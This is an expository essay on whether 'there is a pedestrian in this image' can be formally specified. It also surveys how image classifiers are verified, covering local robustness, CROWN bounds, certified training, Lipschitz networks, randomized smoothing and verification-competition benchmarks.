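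A colour picture with n pixels is a list of 3n numbers from 0 to 255, and every such list is formally an image, though one filled at random looks like static. Girard-Satabin and colleagues point out that few of these lists make sense and that nobody can describe which ones do, so "for all images" has no useful formula either.

No known list of conditions picks out photographs and nothing else. For example, neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so a formula could limit the average difference between neighbours. That would exclude static but admit any smooth smear of colour, and a tight limit would exclude a sharp photograph of gravel. More conditions would bring the set of allowed images closer to real photographs.

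The domain argument explains why engineers cannot use "all realistic images" as a precondition, but it doesn't show that Ped cannot be written as a formula. A precondition that is too wide doesn't make a proof wrong, since whatever holds for all arrays also holds for photographs. It becomes a problem when the requirement makes no sense on the extra inputs. For example, "gives the right label" cannot cover static, because static has no right label. A formula for Ped would remove this problem, because an array that shows a pedestrian is already a picture of something.

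### Checking a yes-or-no answer

The circularity argument is stronger. Lemesle and colleagues make it about classification in general, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues apply it to pedestrians, arguing that anyone who could read the number and positions of pedestrians from an image without mistakes would already have solved the problem.

The argument fails for sorting and for power grids, where people can check an answer without knowing how to find one. The difference is the number of possible answers. Suppose a program can evaluate a postcondition Q(x, y) that is true exactly when y is the right answer for picture x. For a pedestrian detector, y is either "yes" or "no", so evaluating Q(x, yes) is enough to determine whether the picture contains a pedestrian. The specification is therefore itself a pedestrian detector that makes no mistakes. Using the same method on a power grid would mean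 trying every combination of generator outputs, which is infeasible, so checking a solution there can take far less computation than finding one.

Such a formula could still be useful. The ACAS Xu look-up table already solved its task, but engineers still wanted networks because the table was too big. Similarly, a correct pedestrian formula that took an hour per picture would be too slow to use in a car but would still be an excellent specification. The argument does establish that writing an exact specification of a yes-or-no recognition task is as hard as building an exact recogniser.

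An approximate formula for "there is a pedestrian in this image" is easy to obtain. A network trained to detect pedestrians is one, since its weights and ReLUs form a finite expression that a verifier can process. Engineers could use one such network to define "pedestrian" when verifying another, but the proof would then rely on a definition that includes the first network's mistakes.

### Legs, arms and heads

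Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, suspect that perception may be inherently unspecifiable, because rules only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian" and people also need examples. By rules they mean necessary and sufficient conditions. A definition of "pedestrian" needs both necessary conditions, which every pedestrian meets, and sufficient conditions, which only pedestrians meet.

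Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, try out a sufficient condition for being a pedestrian: an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing up. They note that it misses people in wheelchairs, people with one arm and people whose heads are hidden behind something. It also isn't quite sufficient, because a shop-window mannequin has all the parts. Elsewhere they suggest a separate rule to exclude figures in shop windows.

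These exceptions do less damage than one might think, because engineers settle vague words by decree all the time. "Straight ahead" has no sharp edge, and property 3 of ACAS Xu simply puts a number on it. A carmaker could equally decree that wheelchair users count as pedestrians and mannequins don't. But "straight ahead" had a coordinate to attach the number to. Salay and Czarnecki write their condition in logic, in roughly this form:

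there are parts l, l′, a, a′, t, h in x such that Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, a, a′, t, h)

They then observe that this explains one undefined word with four others, and that a leg is no easier to define in pixels than a pedestrian. They call this the *grounding problem*. To address it, they suggest deformable part models, which represent a body as a jointed figure that a program can fit to an image. People can judge whether such a figure is sensible. However, part of the model is still learned from examples, so people write only part of the definition.

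### What ISO 26262 asks of a specification

The missing definition is a practical problem for carmakers because of ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, first published in November 2011. Developers start from a safety goal, such as preventing unintended emergency braking. They refine it into requirements for the system, then for hardware and software, then for individual units of code, and check each level against the one above. Under the standard, the specification of a software unit should describe its behaviour in enough detail for someone to implement it.

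Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues found in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* that this chain breaks at object recognition. Developers have only labelled recordings to connect the system's safety requirements to the software's. A network meets this "specification" if it handles the recordings correctly, but the recordings don't define what it should do with any other input. Unit tests can confirm that each neuron computes its function correctly, but not whether the car will brake when nothing is there. They illustrate the problem with a straight line fitted to a few points from a sine curve. The line matches those points quite well, but it can't match the whole curve, whatever its slope.

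Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of the standard's recommended verification and testing remains usable when the specification is missing or the implementation is unreadable. They counted the methods, giving the highly recommended ones double weight. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain usable, even if engineers can read the implementation. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, such as a neural network, 97% of the testing methods remain usable but only 26% of the verification methods do. So a formula for "pedestrian" would make nearly all of the testing usable, but much of the verification would still be unusable because engineers can't read the network.

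None of these authors concludes that cars must not use neural networks. Salay and colleagues recommend that the standard stop requiring a complete specification where perception is involved. Salay and Czarnecki would instead require the strongest partial specification that developers can find, and would add requirements on the training and test data.

They would also make developers ask whether the system needs recognition at all. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" has no complete specification, but they think "detect all obstacles within 10 metres" does, because radar and laser scanners can measure obstacles. A car that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian. The substitute fails if the car has to choose which of two obstacles to hit. Radar may also measure obstacles less reliably than they suggest, since Spanfelner and colleagues mention that it can mistake a drinks can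 or a gully cover for a car.

### Which kind of impossibility?

None of the arguments shows that the formula is impossible in principle, and for digital images of a fixed size, one exists. There are finitely many such images, so a table labeling each one would serve as the formula, once someone had settled the doubtful cases. But the table would be far too large to write down. Even for black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, or about 10³⁰.

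They also do not show that every correct formula is too long to use. The table is only one of many possible formulas. People recognise pedestrians with a brain of limited size, and networks with tens of millions of weights do it well most of the time, which suggests that formulas of manageable length can classify most images correctly. It is unknown whether any of them is correct for every image.

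It remains true that nobody can write an exact formula without solving the recognition task. The circularity argument supports this claim well, and the grounding problem explains why defining a pedestrian in words does not avoid that work. Even solving the task would not be quite enough, because a recogniser that never erred could serve as a full specification only if somebody knew that it never erred.

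Lemesle and colleagues call the definition of a pedestrian in an image an open question. They hope that simulators or image generators may provide a definition, as Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose. Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, asks "How do you specify 'a car'?" and recommends starting with a requirement on the whole vehicle instead.

### Conditions that every pedestrian meets

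A partial specification doesn't need a definition of a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, and Salay and Czarnecki lowered this to 8 feet a year later. The tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, measured 8 feet 11 inches, so the 8-foot limit is not strictly true. Salay and Czarnecki claim only that it holds with high likelihood.

Height in feet is not in the picture, but a distance sensor can supply what is missing. In a simple camera model, an object H metres tall at a distance of d metres appears h = F·H/d pixels tall, where F is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose F is 1,000, the network receives d from a laser scanner along with the picture, and it draws a box around anything that it takes for a pedestrian. Nine feet is 2.74 metres, so the requirement is

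N reports a pedestrian in a box h pixels tall ⟹ h·d/1000 ≤ 2.74

A box 300 pixels tall at 10 metres would mean a pedestrian 3 metres tall, so it breaks the rule. The rule needs no formula for Ped, makes sense for every array of pixels, including static, and uses only quantities a verifier can handle. Developers can also build such a rule into training, or have a monitor check it while the car drives. Salay and Czarnecki list other possible rules, namely that a pedestrian must be within some distance of the road and that an outline of a certain shape must fit around the figure.

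These conditions prevent false alarms, which can make a self-braking car brake needlessly. They don't prevent missed pedestrians, since a network that never reports a pedestrian satisfies all of them. Ruling out misses requires a sufficient condition for a pedestrian being in the image, which is hard to write because of the grounding problem. One sufficient condition is easy to write: "this array differs by at most ε in each pixel from a certain photograph in which people have seen a pedestrian". This is the precondition of local robustness, which is a large part of why so many proofs concern local robustness.

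Salay and Czarnecki also propose invariances. If moveRight shifts the content of a picture one pixel to the right, a pedestrian classifier F should satisfy

for all x: F(moveRight(x)) = F(x)

Taken literally, this requirement would make the classifier useless. Suppose the picture is w pixels wide and moveRight fills the empty column with black. After w shifts, the whole picture is black, so the classifier must give every picture the answer it gives to a black one. The engineer wants the answer to stay the same as long as the pedestrian remains in view, and that again requires a formula for the pedestrian.

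### Requirements from human eyesight

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) measure people's decisions instead of defining the object. They argue that if a change to a picture does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the network's either.

They chose eight kinds of change, among them frost, blur, noise and loss of contrast, and showed original and altered pictures to about 2,000 people. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and the participant had to say whether it showed a car. To compare different kinds of change on one scale, Hu and colleagues computed a visual change Δ for each altered picture with existing formulas for image quality. Δ is 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the picture, and it approaches 1 as the picture degrades. They then looked for the Δ at which people's accuracy dropped significantly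 below their accuracy on the originals. For frost it was 0.84, which gives the requirement

accuracy on frosted pictures with Δ ≤ 0.84 ≥ accuracy on the original pictures

A second requirement is only that the network give the same answer as before, so checking it needs no labels. The frost limit for this requirement was 0.91.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 trained image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence, but a network could fail even if it lost little accuracy. ResNet50, a widely used network, lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy under noise, with a standard deviation of 0.61. To pass with that much spread, it would have had to score a full percentage point higher on noisy pictures than on clean ones, which was impossible because it already scored 99.5% on the clean ones. The sizes of the losses are more informative than the failures. Networks lost about half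 a percentage point or less on photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and between 0.8 and 8 points on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10, another collection.

These requirements concern average accuracy over all the pictures a camera might deliver. Nobody has a formula for that set of pictures, so Hu and colleagues estimated the averages from samples and gave no proofs. The thresholds also depend on the kind of picture. For frost, the accuracy threshold was 0.84 on ImageNet and 0.61 on CIFAR-10. Still, the method gives engineers a justified number for how much frost a network should tolerate, which they would otherwise have to guess. It also relies on the people who labelled the original pictures for the meaning of "car".

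### Image tasks that do have formulas

Some questions about pictures have exact answers in terms of pixels. Average brightness is the simplest case, and it can support a useful safety requirement:

average brightness of x below 3 ⟹ N(x) = "no usable view"

A rule against reporting an empty road for any nearly black image would stop a network from doing so when mud covers the lens. Writing this rule doesn't require knowing what any of those images shows.

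For printed codes such as supermarket barcodes, a published standard fixes which pattern of dark and light stripes stands for which digit. The digits must also pass a check. After every second digit is multiplied by 3, the sum of all the values must be a multiple of 10. For a flat, clean, well-aligned scan, the right answer is therefore a formula in the pixel values. The circularity argument applies here too, but it is harmless because the formula is known and the task is solved. The formula doesn't cover a photograph of a crumpled crisp packet, because a program first has to find the code and straighten it, and the standard doesn't define how the stripes look on a crumpled surface.

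Barcodes have a formula because people invented their meaning and wrote it down. Nobody designed pedestrians to be readable from pixels.

### Acceleration traces and program files

Measured quantities can raise the same problem in a milder form. An airbag should open in an accident and stay closed otherwise. Its sensor measures acceleration, which has a unit and a clear meaning, but no sensor measures whether an accident is happening, so designers choose a threshold of acceleration above which the airbag opens. Spanfelner and colleagues cite a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009, in which a pothole produced enough acceleration to set off an airbag. The formula "acceleration above the threshold" does not correctly define an accident, but the range in which it is wrong is narrow enough for engineers to accept it. No comparably simple condition on pixels comes close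 to separating pictures with pedestrians from pictures without. The sensor histories of worn aircraft parts are an intermediate case, because every measurement has a name but no formula describes the pattern that wear leaves in them.

A program file is a list of bytes in which byte 500 has no fixed meaning, because inserting one instruction near the start moves everything after it. By that test the input is unstructured. Yet "this program will at some point delete a file" has a precise definition, because the processor's manual defines exactly what every instruction does. That is not enough for a malware detector, since ransomware and a legitimate encryption tool may perform the same operations, and the bytes do not show whether the owner consented. Even the precisely defined property cannot always be checked. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file,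 at least if programs may use unlimited memory (a standard result of computability theory). Pedestrians present the opposite problem, because people can recognize one at a glance but cannot write the definition.

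## What can be proved about an image classifier?

Most proofs about image classifiers concern local robustness, which requires the same answer for every image close to a given photograph. This property can be specified without a formula that defines "pedestrian". A classifier outputs one score for each class, such as "ship" or "deer", and its answer is the class with the highest score.

### The same answer for nearby images

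Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, define local robustness around an image x₀ with radius ε as

for all x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⟹ class(N(x)) = class(N(x₀))

Here ‖x − x₀‖ is the distance between the two images, and class(N(x)) is the class with the highest score. The formula has no term for what the image shows, so it applies equally well to a network that sorts images into unnamed classes.

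Local robustness can hold even around a misclassified image, because it requires only that the network's answer stay the same, not that it be correct. If a network labels a photograph of a pedestrian "lamp post" and does the same for every image within ε of it, the network is locally robust around that photograph, and a verifier may well prove it. A network that answers "lamp post" for every possible image is locally robust everywhere, at any radius.

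Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, use a version that rules this out:

for all x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⟹ class(N(x)) = y₀

The specification relies on a person to look at each image x₀ and supply the label y₀ for what it shows. The formula also assumes that y₀ is correct for every other image within ε of x₀, which is plausible only if ε is small.

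### Two distances

The *maximum-change distance*, written L∞, is the largest change in any single coordinate. The *Euclidean distance*, written L2, is the ordinary straight-line distance, extended to many coordinates:

‖x − x₀‖∞ = max |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ|

‖x − x₀‖₂ = √( Σ (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ)² )

Researchers usually scale brightness to run from 0 to 1. Image files store 256 levels, so researchers often write radii as fractions of 255. An L∞ radius of 2/255 lets every colour value of every pixel change by up to two levels.

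The two distances can rank the same changes differently. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates. Changing all of them by 0.01 gives an L∞ distance of 0.01 and an L2 distance of 0.55. Changing a single coordinate by 0.55 gives the same L2 distance, but an L∞ distance of 0.55, which is 55 times larger.

A radius means little without the distance measure and the size of the picture. An L2 radius of 1 allows one colour value to go from 0 to 1. If the same L2 change is spread evenly over the 150,528 coordinates of a 224 by 224 pixel picture, each coordinate moves by about 0.0026, which is less than one brightness level.

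The useful radius also has an upper limit. If two images with different labels are no more than 2ε apart, the image halfway between them is within ε of both. The network can't give it both labels, so the requirement must fail for at least one of the two. In L∞, a grey image with every coordinate at 0.5 is within 0.5 of every other image, so no classifier can meet the requirement at ε = 0.5 for two images from different classes.

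Some proofs use other sets of nearby images. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) lists three: images in which a few pixels change arbitrarily, images in which one rectangular patch changes arbitrarily, and images with a limited rotation or change in brightness or contrast. The first two split into many separate problems, one for each choice of pixels or position of the patch. A grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels has about 80 million choices of three pixels, and 576 positions for a patch of 5 by 5. Verifiers avoid checking every triple separately by proving robustness for larger groups of pixels, each of which contains many triples.

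### A linear classifier by hand

For a classifier without ReLUs, a proof takes one line. Suppose a picture has three coordinates, and there are two classes, A and B. The *margin* is the score of A minus the score of B:

m(x) = 0.5·x₁ − 0.25·x₂ + 0.25·x₃ − 0.05

Suppose every coordinate of a central image is 0.5. Its margin is 0.2, so the classifier labels it A. We want to know how far the coordinates can move before the label could change.

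If each coordinate may change by at most ε, the worst change lowers x₁, raises x₂ and lowers x₃, each by the full ε. The margin falls by

0.5·ε + 0.25·ε + 0.25·ε = 1.0·ε

No other permitted change lowers the margin further. It stays positive for every ε below 0.2, which proves local robustness at all those radii. At 0.2 the scores are tied, and at 0.21 the picture (0.29, 0.71, 0.29) has a margin of −0.01, so it is a counterexample.

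For the Euclidean distance, the worst change runs directly against the weights. It lowers the margin by ε times their Euclidean length:

√(0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.612

The safe radius is therefore 0.2/0.612, or about 0.327. With more than two classes, the same calculation applies to each rival class, and the safe radius is the smallest of the results.

The calculation also suggests why image classifiers are fragile. If a linear classifier for pictures with 3,072 coordinates has weights that are each only 0.01 in size, changing one coordinate by ε lowers the margin by at most 0.01·ε, but changing every coordinate by ε in the worst direction lowers it by 30.72·ε. A margin of 0.2 stays positive under such a change only up to ε = 0.0065, or less than two brightness levels.

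### Linear bounds for ReLU networks

A ReLU network isn't linear, but a verifier can look for a linear function that is at most the margin for every image within ε. The one-line calculation then checks whether that function is positive for all of these images. If it is, the margin is positive too, which completes the proof.

A ReLU whose input cannot change sign within the permitted set is *stable* and needs no approximation, because it is linear there. For an unstable unit, whose input z ranges from a negative l to a positive u, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the two lines that verifiers use:

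λ·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope λ between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through zero.

Consider a classifier of two-pixel pictures. Write δ₁ and δ₂ for the changes from the central image, each between −ε and ε, and suppose that the margin is

m = 0.2 + δ₁ − ReLU(δ₁ + δ₂)

The input to the ReLU ranges from −2ε to 2ε, so the unit is unstable. Interval analysis bounds δ₁ and the ReLU output separately, taking the lowest δ₁ and the highest ReLU output, which gives a margin of at least 0.2 − ε − 2ε = 0.2 − 3ε. This proves robustness only for ε below 0.067.

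With l = −2ε and u = 2ε, the upper line is 0.5·(δ₁ + δ₂) + ε. Putting it in place of the ReLU gives

m ≥ 0.2 − ε + 0.5·δ₁ − 0.5·δ₂

The worst change lowers the right-hand side by another ε, so the margin is at least 0.2 − 2ε. This proves robustness at every radius below 0.1. As with zonotopes, the bound improves because the δ₁ terms partly cancel.

Branch and bound, which splits an unstable unit into its two linear cases, does better still. If δ₁ + δ₂ is at least 0, the margin is 0.2 − δ₂. If the sum is negative, the margin is 0.2 + δ₁. Neither margin can fall below 0.2 − ε, so one split proves that the margin is positive at every radius below 0.2. No method can do better, because the scores can tie at ε = 0.2.

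In a deep network, CROWN works backwards from the margin. At each layer it replaces every unstable ReLU with its upper line if the ReLU's output lowers the margin, and with its lower line if the output raises it. The result is a single linear expression in the pixels that bounds the margin from below. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes λ to raise this bound. β-CROWN adds the conditions from the splits, such as "this unit's input is negative", and can handle thousands of cases in parallel on a graphics card. The competition winner α,β-CROWN combines the two.

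A larger radius makes more units unstable, and each unstable unit adds slack to the bounds and can double the number of cases. Deciding local robustness for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Memory also limits verification. In an example by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take 4 gigabytes before a verifier has stored any bounds. They split the weights between two graphics cards without changing the computed bounds. On some networks, this reduced peak memory use by 34% to 39%.

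Each proof covers the surroundings of one image, so a developer needs thousands of proofs to assess a network. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen save time by covering several images in one proof. Their tool follows each image's surroundings separately through the first layers, then encloses several similar sets of outputs in one larger set and follows that through the rest of the network. If the joint proof fails, the tool removes the image that seems responsible and continues with the others. On networks for small images, this reduced the average total time from 13 hours to 5.

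### Training networks that are easier to prove

Ordinary training makes the average error on the example images small, while training for robustness tries to make the *worst* error on any image within ε of each example small. Finding that worst error exactly is as hard as verification, so training methods approximate it in one of two ways.

*Adversarial training* searches near each training image for one on which the network does badly, and trains the network on that image. The search may miss the worst image, so it can underestimate the worst-case error. The resulting networks resist attacks much better than ordinary ones but are often hard to verify.

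*Certified training* calculates bounds on the scores and trains the network to reduce the largest error possible within those bounds. This error can overestimate the true worst-case error but never underestimates it. When it is small enough for a training example, the bounds already prove robustness around that example.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos note that the best current methods use plain intervals for this, although intervals give the loosest bounds. Loose bounds matter less in training than in verification, because training can change the weights until intervals work well on them. However, this rules out many weights that would classify accurately.

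Recent methods therefore relax the requirement. MTL-IBP combines the two kinds of error:

training error = α·(error permitted by the bounds) + (1 − α)·(error found by searching)

The network is easier to verify when α is near 1 and usually more accurate when α is near 0. SABR searches for an adversarial image and calculates intervals only for a small box around it, with sides of τ·ε for some τ below 1. This box doesn't cover the whole region around the original image, so a small SABR training error doesn't prove that the network is robust. This isn't a problem, because a verifier checks the network after training.

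### How much accuracy a developer can certify

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves it robust. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos searched automatically for good settings for four such training methods, then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows the highest certified accuracies from 2025 and 2026 in their comparison. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in 10 classes, and Tiny ImageNet contains somewhat larger ones in 200 classes.

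| Pictures | L∞ radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.52% | 94.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 39.75% | 30.67% |

The third row comes from a comparison that Mao and colleagues published in 2025. The new search did not beat it, and reached 35.35%.

Robustness is easier to prove for digits, partly because most of their pixels are almost black or white. On photographs, networks trained to be verifiable are much less accurate. Networks trained only for accuracy classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 correctly, while the network in the second row misclassifies one picture in five even when no pixels are changed. It classifies another 15% correctly, but for these the verifier either found a counterexample or ran out of time. At 8/255, almost half of the answers are wrong even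 on unchanged pictures.

Progress at the larger radius has nearly stopped. Interval training reached 34.97% certified accuracy in 2021, less than half a percentage point below the 2025 figure. Better settings still helped at 2/255, and they raised certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by almost three points.

Even these figures are too high as estimates for new pictures, because Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, like most researchers in the field, chose the settings by their results on the test images. They call this practice clearly problematic. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search using a separate set of images to choose the settings, the results on the test images were worse in nearly every comparison. The proofs remain valid, since each concerns a particular network and image.

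Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. For one MTL-IBP network from 2024, linear bounds alone certified 51.35% of CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and complete verification raised this to 63.24%. Certified accuracy is therefore only a lower bound on how often a network is both right and robust.

### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A developer can also build the network so that its scores cannot change quickly as the input changes. A function is *L-Lipschitz* if the distance between any two outputs is at most L times the distance between their inputs. The margin of the linear classifier above is 0.612-Lipschitz in the Euclidean distance, which is why its safe radius was 0.2/0.612.

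For a network with many classes, suppose that the whole list of scores is L-Lipschitz. The difference between two scores can change at most √2 times as fast as the list, because one score may rise while the other falls. If the highest score leads the second by m, the answer is therefore safe for every L2 change shorter than

m/(√2·L)

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such work, explains that a developer who knows L can certify an image by running the network once, without branch and bound. The formula applies to any image, including ones nobody has collected yet, but it may give a useless radius where the lead is small.

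Almost every standard network without attention layers is L-Lipschitz for some L, but L may be unknown, or so large that the certified radii are tiny. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid L, but for 20 layers that can each double a distance, the product is 2²⁰, or about a million. Developers therefore use layers that never increase the distance between two inputs, which gives L = 1. A lead of 0.2 then certifies an L2 radius of 0.141, or about 36/255, a common test radius for these networks.

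Critics have long objected that such networks do poorly on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales the approach to around a billion weights and improves on earlier certified results for ImageNet by 3% at an L2 radius of 36/255 and by 8% at a radius of 1. The two results come from separately trained networks.

### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* gives a guarantee for almost any classifier f, however large, but the guarantee applies to a modified version of f, called the *smoothed classifier* g. For a picture x, g returns the answer that f is most likely to give when random noise, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, is added to every coordinate of x.

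Suppose that f answers "ship" for a share p of the noisy copies of x, and p is more than one half. Then g answers "ship" for every picture whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

This holds because moving x a short distance shifts the cloud of noisy copies only a little, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies that f classifies as "ship" from the rest, and x moves straight towards it. Moving a distance r then lowers the share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). For p = 0.9 and r = 0.3, the share is still at least 0.75. This lower bound falls to one half at r = R. The argument doesn't depend on the internals of f, so f can be a network far too large for any verifier.

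This result is exact, but nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so a program estimates it by sampling. It might draw 100,000 noisy copies, count the answers and calculate a lower limit for p that has at most a 0.001 probability of being wrong. If all 100,000 answers are "ship", the lower limit is about 0.99993 and the radius for σ = 0.5 is about 1.9. With only 1,000 copies, the radius is no more than 1.23, even if all the answers agree.

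The 0.001 is the chance that an unlucky draw of noise produces too large a radius for a given picture. If the lower limit is right, g gives the same answer for *every* picture within the radius, so the 0.001 is not the share of nearby pictures that may break the property. Over 10,000 test pictures, a developer should allow for up to about ten wrong certificates.

The deployed system also has to approximate g by sampling, so it must run the network many times per picture and has a small chance of giving a different answer from g. A larger σ increases the radius for a given p, but the extra noise makes the pictures harder to recognise, which lowers p and the ordinary accuracy.

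Some competition tools offer a different kind of probabilistic result. Kaulen and colleagues describe a mode of NNV that uses *conformal prediction* and handles larger networks than NNV's exact methods. Conformal prediction uses samples to estimate how often a newly drawn input will give an output outside a predicted range. Such a result can be correct even if a counterexample exists, as long as random draws seldom hit one.

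### Image problems in the verification competition

The 2025 competition included image networks with up to 138 million weights. The table shows some of its benchmarks, with the ACAS Xu aircraft networks and a sentence classifier for comparison. The *effective input dimension* is meant to be the number of input values that a specification allows to vary.

| Benchmark | What the network receives | Effective input dimension | Weights | Required property |
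|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | distance, angles and speeds | 5 | 13,000 | suitable advice in given encounters |
| safeNLP | an encoded sentence | 30 | 4,000 | same class throughout a box around rewordings |
| CIFAR-100 | a small photograph | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | local robustness |
| TinyImageNet | a photograph | 9,408 | 3.6 million | local robustness |
| Traffic signs | a photograph of a road sign | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.7 million | local robustness |
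| VGGNet16 | a larger photograph | about 150,000 | 138 million | local robustness |
| MetaRoom | a view of an indoor object | 5,376 | 0.5–7.4 million | same class after a tiny camera movement |
| cGAN | a distance and four noise values | 5 | 0.5–68 million | generated picture shows the requested distance |
| LinearizeNN | an aircraft's position and heading, and two noise values | 4 | 203,000 | output close to a linear formula |

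The figure for TinyImageNet matches images of 56 by 56 pixels, but the benchmark's designers give the size as 64 by 64, which would make 12,288 input values.

The image networks have far more inputs than the aircraft networks, but their specifications contain much less knowledge of the task. An ACAS Xu formula describes a situation in the air and restricts the advice the network may give. The local robustness formulas differ only in the central image, its label and the radius.

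A tool's success rate on these benchmarks does not measure certified accuracy, because the designers selected the problems. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images that simple linear bounds could settle. About 18% of the CIFAR-100 problems they kept have known counterexamples, which helps expose tools that report false proofs. The traffic-sign benchmark tests each of its three networks on only three randomly chosen pictures, at five radii per picture.

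The input dimension can also make a proof seem to cover more than it does. The VGGNet16 problems allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. In a one-pixel problem, the network still has 138 million weights, but nearly all of its input values are fixed.

In cGAN and LinearizeNN, the effective dimension is small because an image-generating network makes the picture from a few numbers. The designers join this generator to the network that processes the picture and treat the pair as one network with four or five inputs. The pixels become intermediate results, so a verifier can split the ranges of those few inputs, as it does for ACAS Xu. The proof covers only pictures that this generator can produce.

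The three-coordinate classifier shows the effect without a generator. Suppose that the only permitted change is in overall brightness, which adds the same t to every coordinate. The margin becomes

0.2 + (0.5 − 0.25 + 0.25)·t = 0.2 + 0.5·t

It stays positive as long as the picture gets darker by less than 0.4. The L∞ proof reached only 0.2 because it also had to cover pictures in which one coordinate rises while the others fall. A specification with one varying number is easier to prove here and closer to something that happens to a real camera.

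MetaRoom lacks this advantage. Its camera either moves forwards or backwards by about a hundredth of a millimetre or rotates around one axis by a few ten-thousandths of a degree, so a single number describes each change. However, the benchmark gives the verifier 5,376 separate ranges, each running from the lowest to the highest value that a pixel takes during the movement. Most combinations of values within these ranges match no position of the camera, so a counterexample may be a picture that the camera could never take.

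## Does a small change in pixels leave the meaning unchanged?

A proof of local robustness is useful only if every image within ε of a photograph shows the same thing as the photograph. A verifier cannot check this because we have no formula for what an image shows. Distance in pixels is often a poor substitute for difference in meaning, since images that are far apart can show the same thing and images that are close together can show different things.

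### Moving a picture by one pixel

People hardly notice when a picture moves sideways by one pixel, but Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that this is a large change for most pictures by any of the usual distances. Suppose a handwritten 1 is a white vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall, on a black background. If the stroke moves one pixel to the right, 20 pixels turn from white to black and another 20 from black to white. The L2 distance between the two pictures is √40, or about 6.3, and the L∞ distance is 1. No two pictures can be more than 1 apart in L∞ distance, so an L∞ specification wide enough to include the shifted stroke would require the network to answer "1" for every picture.

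Proofs at ordinary radii therefore leave out many harmless changes, and networks can fail badly on those. Gilmer and colleagues took a digit classifier that had withstood many attacks at an L∞ radius of 0.3. They changed only background pixels more than two steps from any bright part of the digit, but allowed changes of any size. The digits remained readable, but the network's accuracy under this attack was zero. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also caused mistakes, after a median of six tries.

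### Digits that people relabel

An *invariance-based error* occurs when a change to a picture alters its meaning but not the network's answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such errors in the handwritten digits of MNIST. In one of their examples, changing only 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5.

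Tramèr and colleagues used a program to alter pictures of digits. For each picture, the program searched for the most similar picture of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used the match to alter the original within a fixed radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the radius. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

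| L∞ radius | Who altered the digits | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | nobody | 0% |
| 0.3 | program | 21% |
| 0.3 | researcher | 26% |
| 0.4 | program | 37% |
| 0.4 | researcher | 88% |

They then tested a network that Zhang and colleagues trained in 2019, which had a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program altered at this radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, roughly as expected from the proofs, but agreed with the people on only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with them on 12%, about the rate of random guessing among ten digits.

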